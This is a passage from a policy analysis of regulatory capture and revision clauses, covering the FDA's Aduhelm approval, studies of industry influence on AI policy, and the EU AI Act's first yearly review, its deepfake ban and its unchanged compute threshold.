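In a December 2022 staff report, two committees of the House of Representatives counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and found that the agency had not properly recorded all its contacts. FDA staff and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the advisers that presented the evidence favourably. After months of considering ordinary approval, the agency switched to the accelerated route within weeks. Biogen initially priced the drug at $56,000 a year.

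All this shows unusually close cooperation and poor record-keeping, but not that Biogen bought the decision or that officials knowingly put the company first. The FDA's internal review found its staff's dealings with Biogen appropriate, though the agency had an interest in clearing itself. Patients with few alternatives had also pressed for approval. A later drug of the same type modestly slowed the disease in a large trial and won full approval in 2023, so the officials' confidence in amyloid had some basis.

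Medicare limited the loss to the public by covering Aduhelm only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024, six years before its confirmatory results were due. Medicare could judge the evidence separately because it did not answer to the FDA and had its own budget to protect.

### Influence over AI policy

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, but many worried about the industry's influence. They mentioned these channels most often:

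| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| The status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried more about rules that were too weak or absent than about strict rules that protect established companies. One described attempts to raise the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. The industry could fairly object that the study excluded anyone then working for a developer. Its 17 interviews can identify channels of influence but not measure how well they work.

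*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and counts 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the 75 from Reuters. Before discussing their differences, the two people who read each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Some of their mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do, would on their own fall well short of the Carpenter and Moss tests.

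A more systematic study by Tran and colleagues, published in November 2026, covers 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence in these comments than most other groups did, although one theory of capture predicts that companies will overwhelm officials with technical material. At equal length, comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses, and comments from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Trade associations, which often speak for the same businesses, cited 1.7 times as many.

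This is evidence only against capture through formal comments. The researchers left out reports that commenters had attached, so they may have missed some of what companies supplied, and they did not test whether any comment changed a decision. If AI regulators work as EPA did on toxic air pollutants, much of the influence will come before the comment period opens.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is prone to capture because the technology changes fast, companies know more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources. These conditions would also make it hard to carry out a review without the companies' help. Other groups could steer a review too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to professions whose income AI threatens, including lawyers, teachers and health workers. They might press for a stricter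 rule to protect their jobs and call it a safety measure.

### When officials widen the law

Officials can also misuse a review without help from industry. An agency that wants a larger budget, or fears blame for an accident it failed to prevent, may extend a law well beyond what legislators approved. Arnold and Bernardo give the example of an update that increases the number of regulated models by several orders of magnitude. A compute threshold makes this easy because officials need to change only one number. By the counts given earlier, a threshold a hundred times lower than the EU's would have covered roughly ten times as many models in 2025.

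Covering too many models deserves as much concern as capture, because an agency that covered hundreds of harmless models would waste its staff's time and developers' money. Arnold and Bernardo favour a purpose clause, which could direct the regulator to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little risk, though nobody has yet tested such a clause in AI law. They would also require stronger evidence before an update covered openly released models that the law had exempted.

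Courts already provide some protection in the United States. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could not use an old section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal without clearer authority from Congress. An AI agency that stretched a catastrophe law to cover ordinary chatbots would risk a similar defeat. But a regulator that fears losing in court may hesitate to make a justified update, so the limits on its authority need to be clear.

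### Safeguards with a record

Courts correct some bad decisions, but they review few of them. Wagner, in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found that courts had reviewed only 8% of 90 air-toxics rules, or about seven. Those who sue are also not always the same as those who took part earlier. Research cited by Wagner and colleagues found that of 267 people and groups that commented on a rule about wood preservatives, only three went to court. Two environmental groups had won changes during the comment period but did not join the lawsuit, which undid some of their gains.

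Court rulings can also arrive too late or not at all. The EPA committee had already given its advice on particles when judges ruled against the grant ban. In 2019 a federal court refused to hear a challenge to the second vehicle evaluation, because the evaluation only led to a new rule and did not itself change the old one. For courts to check an AI law's reviews, the law would have to say that people can challenge a review's conclusion directly.

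Public records make influence easier to detect. EPA's logs made the count of early contacts possible, while gaps in the FDA's records hampered the Aduhelm investigation. But public records don't seem to balance participation, since industry dominated the air-toxics rules even though EPA was keeping logs. Records of early contact can still provide evidence for a later challenge. In 2025, EPA's public files showed a staff member asking a coke producer for specific examples to support delaying new requirements, according to E&E News' *Records show industry sway on toxic emissions rollback*. The meeting minutes listed only EPA employees and industry representatives.

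Independent advisers help when the decision-maker cannot choose them to suit the decision. EPA's duty to explain departures from its committee's advice did little to constrain it in 2020, because the new committee was divided. Fixed terms that a new administration could not cut short would help prevent this. The FDA's advisers were nearly unanimous on Aduhelm, and the agency overruled them. Requiring an agency to publish an answer to its advisers' main objections would not prevent that, but it would at least make the agency's reasons public.

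Broad coalitions also seem to have more influence. Maraam Dwidar's research, discussed in Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially when the comments come from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Such coalitions may, however, form around proposals that would have succeeded anyway. *Policy Influence* reports that coalitions do better when more members of Congress support them, and that those members disproportionately side with business-led groups. A regulator could offset part of this advantage by paying for independent technical help for groups that cannot afford it, starting before it writes the first draft.

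## What AI revision clauses have produced so far

AI law has so far produced only one completed review that can be examined for delay, influence or effect. Of the revision clauses enacted by the EU, California and New York, only the EU's yearly review of its banned and high-risk AI uses had come due by early December 2026. The European Commission finished that review more than nine months late.

One late review is very weak evidence of how often an agency meets its deadlines. An agency that meets 95% of them still has a 5% chance of missing the first, so a single miss does not rule out an on-time rate that high at the usual 5% significance level. Five late reviews in a row would rule out any on-time rate above about 45%, but only if the years were independent, and they may not be, because the same office prepares all of these reviews.

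The table shows how far each clause has got.

| Clause | Condition met | Officially recognised | Reviewed on time | Rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, yearly check of banned and high-risk uses | August 2025 | Yes, since it was a date | No | A new ban followed, mostly for other reasons |
| EU, compute threshold | Many experts think so | Not formally | No deadline to miss | No |
| California, yearly recommendations | Not until 1 January 2027 | – | – | – |
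| US executive order, reporting threshold | Never tested | – | – | Ended with the order |

### The first yearly review

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so the first yearly review was due in August 2025. In June 2025 the Commission postponed it to the autumn because work on the rules for general-purpose models was more urgent, according to *EU AI Act's first review of bans, high-risk uses expected in fall* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission missed that deadline too and adopted the report on 20 May 2026. The delay was slightly shorter than the average the European Court of Auditors found for EU reviews, but because this review is yearly, the second was due about ten weeks after the first report.

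The delay appears to have come from a staff shortage, since the same AI Office was preparing for both tasks. Legislators seem to have noticed the general problem, because in July 2026 the European Union added a requirement to give the AI Office adequate resources, although the amount still depends on the normal budget procedure.

The AI Office used three kinds of evidence, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026):

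- Officials from the member states answered questions at four meetings in May and June 2025, and some governments also sent written statements.
- A public consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025 drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies and 56 from civil society organisations.
- Staff sorted 3,791 incidents reported between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. They took these from a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which collects them largely from news coverage.

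Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws. Many of these were copyright disputes or involved military uses of AI. Another 10% or so concerned products such as medical devices and self-driving vehicles, which the Act treats separately. Staff also set aside some hypothetical cases and some that needed only a label on AI-generated content. That left about 30% of the incidents, or roughly 1,140, for closer study. Two-thirds of these might have involved a banned practice or something similar, and the rest fell in the high-risk areas.

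A practice qualified for a new ban only if it undermined EU values or fundamental rights, was not already on the list, and was not fully covered by other EU laws.

Most governments at the meeting on banned practices saw no need for changes, as did many at the meetings on high-risk uses. They generally thought it was too early to amend the high-risk list because the rules for those uses did not yet apply. The Commission drew a similar conclusion about the bans, writing that its assessment was "still at an early stage". It proposed no changes to the high-risk list but marked several uses for monitoring, including AI companions, debt collection and political disinformation.

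The consultation supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Just over one in ten respondents proposed a new ban, and about one in five proposed changes to the high-risk list. The Commission counted everyone else as satisfied, including those who had not answered the question. The consultation was mainly about how to apply the high-risk rules, so many respondents may have had no opinion on the lists.

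The evidence was also old. The incidents stopped almost a year before the Commission adopted the report, and parts of the text seem to date from before the delay. For example, the Commission wrote that it could evaluate the bans more fully once they had applied for at least a year. By then they had applied for more than fifteen months. (Enforcement would begin only in August 2026, so there was still little practical experience.)

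A method based on incidents can also miss dangerous capabilities, because they are unlikely to appear in the database until somebody has used them. One member state did raise a question about capability when it suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended to create or spread malware that could damage critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing EU laws, including those on cybersecurity and attacks on computer systems, seemed to cover the risk, and marked the idea for monitoring.

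In April 2026, after the Commission had stopped collecting evidence for the report but before it adopted it, the UK's AI Security Institute found that a model could complete a 32-step simulated cyberattack. The finding might not have changed the Commission's answer, which was based on what other laws already covered. But the Commission would have had to consider it if the review had been triggered by capability.

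The Commission's review identified a problem with therapy chatbots that the Commission has little power to fix. In *The Commission reviewed its AI list*, Smith (2026) considers these chatbots the most revealing part of the report and writes that they have caused documented deaths in Europe. The Commission found that most of them match none of the listed high-risk uses. It can add uses only within the eight existing areas, and it does not have to review those areas until August 2028. For now, it wants to see whether the bans on manipulation and the duty to tell users they are talking to a machine reduce the harm.

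Waiting for experience makes sense for judging whether a ban works, but less sense for judging whether the list is incomplete, because officials can often find gaps without having enforced anything. The Commission's staff found the gap on sexual imagery by reading incident reports. Officials will also be able to cite lack of experience for some time, because legislators have postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses until December 2027, after the 2026 and 2027 reviews are due.

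### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The gap concerned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Act already banned some systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The Commission concluded that these bans did not apply, because a system that produces a fake nude picture of someone does not manipulate that person into doing anything.

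On 8 July 2026, seven weeks after the Commission adopted its review, the EU banned such systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the AI Act. The sequence of events makes it doubtful that this was a success for the review clause, although a researcher who simply counted reviews followed by changes would record it as one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
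| February 2026 | Slovenia backs Spain's effort to ban the generation of malicious content |
| March 2026 | Lawmakers and governments are pushing for an explicit ban on sexual deepfakes |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional deal that includes the ban |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission adopts its review |
| 8 July 2026 | Parliament and the Council sign the Digital Omnibus |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban starts to apply |

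Slovenia supported Spain in comments that the Council of the European Union collected from governments in February. In March, Bertuzzi's *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (2026) described the campaign in the negotiations and reported that the Commission had written to Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. The date of the deal comes from FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update*, which is not a strong source, but the campaign was clearly under way well before the review came out.

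The published review therefore cannot have caused the deal. The work behind it may have helped a little, because the letter made it harder to argue that existing law was enough. But Spain and Slovenia had taken their positions by February, before Bertuzzi reported the letter. When legislators explained the ban in the new law's preamble, they mentioned the duty to keep the list of banned practices under review and the spread of "nudification" apps, but not the Commission's report. They would probably have adopted the ban at about the same time without Article 112.

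It mattered more that Parliament and the Council were already negotiating amendments to the same Act and could add the ban to them. The Commission cannot add a banned practice by delegated act, so after finding a gap it can only consider proposing a new law. If it had found this gap a year later, it might have waited much longer for a suitable bill.

The change fits the Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights, and the known pressure for it came from governments and lawmakers. The ban also depends partly on what a system can do. A company may not put a system on the market if its design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and repeatable result, unless the company has taken reasonable measures to prevent them. The ban had applied for only three days by 5 December, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

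### The compute threshold

In the summer of 2025 the Commission seemed ready to change its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plan on 18 September. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and wanted developers to be able to rebut the presumption that their model is risky.

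The Commission could also draw on six external studies of general-purpose models, which it presented in October 2025 (European Commission, 2025). One was the study by Erben and colleagues that recommended 10^26. Others covered how to identify high-impact capabilities directly and whether the number of people a model reaches should count. Many of the reviews discussed earlier began without such preparation.

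In February 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal Commission document had given lower priority to the criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which summarises the same news, lists the "compute-threshold review" among the priorities and the "systemic-risk criteria" among the items the Commission set aside. The reports appear to conflict because the criteria in the first could easily be read to include the compute threshold.

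Both summaries can be right, because the Act gives the Commission separate powers over the threshold and over the criteria for designating individual models. The threshold review probably stayed on the list. LexisNexis adds that it was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting the lower-priority measures in 2026, and that the Commission can choose its own timing where the Act sets none.

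Being on the list did not quickly lead to a new threshold. Bertuzzi reported that, as of April, the Commission had still not committed to an update. The Act still contained the 10^25 threshold in late July. Because the objection period is usually three months, the Commission would have had to adopt a new threshold by about early September for it to be in force by early December. There is no public sign that it did, and it is unclear whether officials are preparing a change.

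If the compute used for the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it rose about sevenfold between the planned briefing and early December 2026. During roughly the same period, the EU proposed, negotiated and brought into force the Digital Omnibus in just over eight months. The ordinary legislative procedure was therefore faster here than delegated acts, which are supposed to be the quicker way to update a law.

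The deadline probably explains the difference. If legislators had done nothing, many duties for high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026, before companies had the standards they needed. No comparable date forced a decision on the threshold. The Commission also had some reason to hesitate, since its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on the same day. Changing the threshold just before then could have confused developers who were preparing to comply.

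Legislators did not use the Omnibus to set a deadline for using the power over the compute threshold, although they set one for another delegated act. The Commission must adopt that act by 2 August 2027 to specify where companies can skip AI Act duties that duplicate equally protective product laws. In July 2025, the Commission had preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider plans to simplify digital rules.

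The Commission has not changed the threshold, so it is too early to judge whether the revision process has been captured. If the Commission does raise the threshold, critics will reasonably ask whether it did so to help French and German companies or for the public-interest reason that Erben and colleagues give. Because it has not yet done so, pressure from two large member states seems not to have been enough on its own to make it act quickly.

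The Commission can also designate a single model as posing systemic risk, but it does not seem to have officially announced any such designation. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new evidence, according to the European Commission's summary of Article 52.

The AI Office has begun to use its other powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after enforcement began. Future requests could ask for exact compute figures and test results, which outsiders now have to estimate. Having that data would remove one practical excuse for not changing the threshold.

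### The readiness trigger that legislators rejected

In the Omnibus negotiations, legislators also had a chance to adopt a trigger based on a condition instead of a date. The trigger concerned the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies were waiting for official European standards before they prepared, because a company that follows a standard can presume it complies with the duties the standard covers.

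According to European Parliament Research, the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start of the rules to its finding that standards and other support were sufficiently available. Companies would then have six months to prepare for the duties on the high-risk uses in Annex III. If the Commission never made the finding, those duties would start on 2 December 2027. The trigger would have depended on the readiness of standards rather than the capability of AI, but it would have worked like a capability trigger, with a condition, an official finding and a legal consequence.

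Parliament and the Council removed the condition and kept the final date. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. The table shows how this affects the high-risk uses in Annex III.

| If the Commission confirmed readiness in | Start under its proposal | Start under the final law |
|---|---|---|
| Early January 2027 | Early July 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
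| Early April 2027 | Early October 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Early June 2027 or later | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

The trigger could therefore only have made the rules start sooner than under the final law. The European Commission wrote in its proposal that its changes would help make implementation "smooth, predictable, and innovation-friendly". A trigger would have spared companies from duties they did not know how to meet, without making the public keep waiting once the standards were ready.

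Legislators agreed that the missing standards and late authorities made the original date of 2 August 2026 unworkable. They do not discuss the rejected trigger in the preamble, but they cite legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays as reasons for the Commission to have its support ready in time. Fixed dates provide more legal certainty than the trigger would have. A company now has about 16 months' notice from the day the Omnibus took effect, but might have had only six months under the proposal. It would also have had to guess when the Commission would consider the standards "sufficiently available", a phrase with no numerical threshold.

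This kind of trigger can also reward delay. Companies help write technical standards, and those that did not want the rules to take effect would have had a reason to work slowly. The final date limited how much they could gain by delaying, and such a limit is useful in any clause that depends on a condition.

Legislators probably gave up little in practice. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. The Commission would have had to confirm readiness before June 2027 to start the rules early. It might also have struggled to decide, as it has with the compute threshold, because the proposal left the judgement to its officials.

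A fixed date does not produce the standards either. If they are still missing in late 2027, legislators can postpone the rules again. The Omnibus, in effect an override, already postponed them once when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old start date.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who fears discrimination by hiring software could criticise the same delay for the opposite reason, because job applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection. Both criticisms are fair in that legislators postponed the dates without settling how strict most of the duties should be.

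### The United States

As of early December, California's Department of Technology appears not to have published its first recommendations under SB 53, which are due by 1 January 2027. Publishing them on time would show only that the department met its deadline, not that legislators act on its advice. The first useful evidence on that will come from the 2027 legislative session. New York's reports do not start until 2028.

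The only federal power to update a general compute threshold was in President Biden's 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, before that power had changed anything. The revocation ended the threshold and the reporting duty along with the power to update them.

The Commerce Department had so little time that this is poor evidence on whether it would have kept the number current. It better shows how easily an updating clause can disappear when it depends on an executive order, since Trump could revoke the order without a review or a finding that 10^26 was the wrong number.
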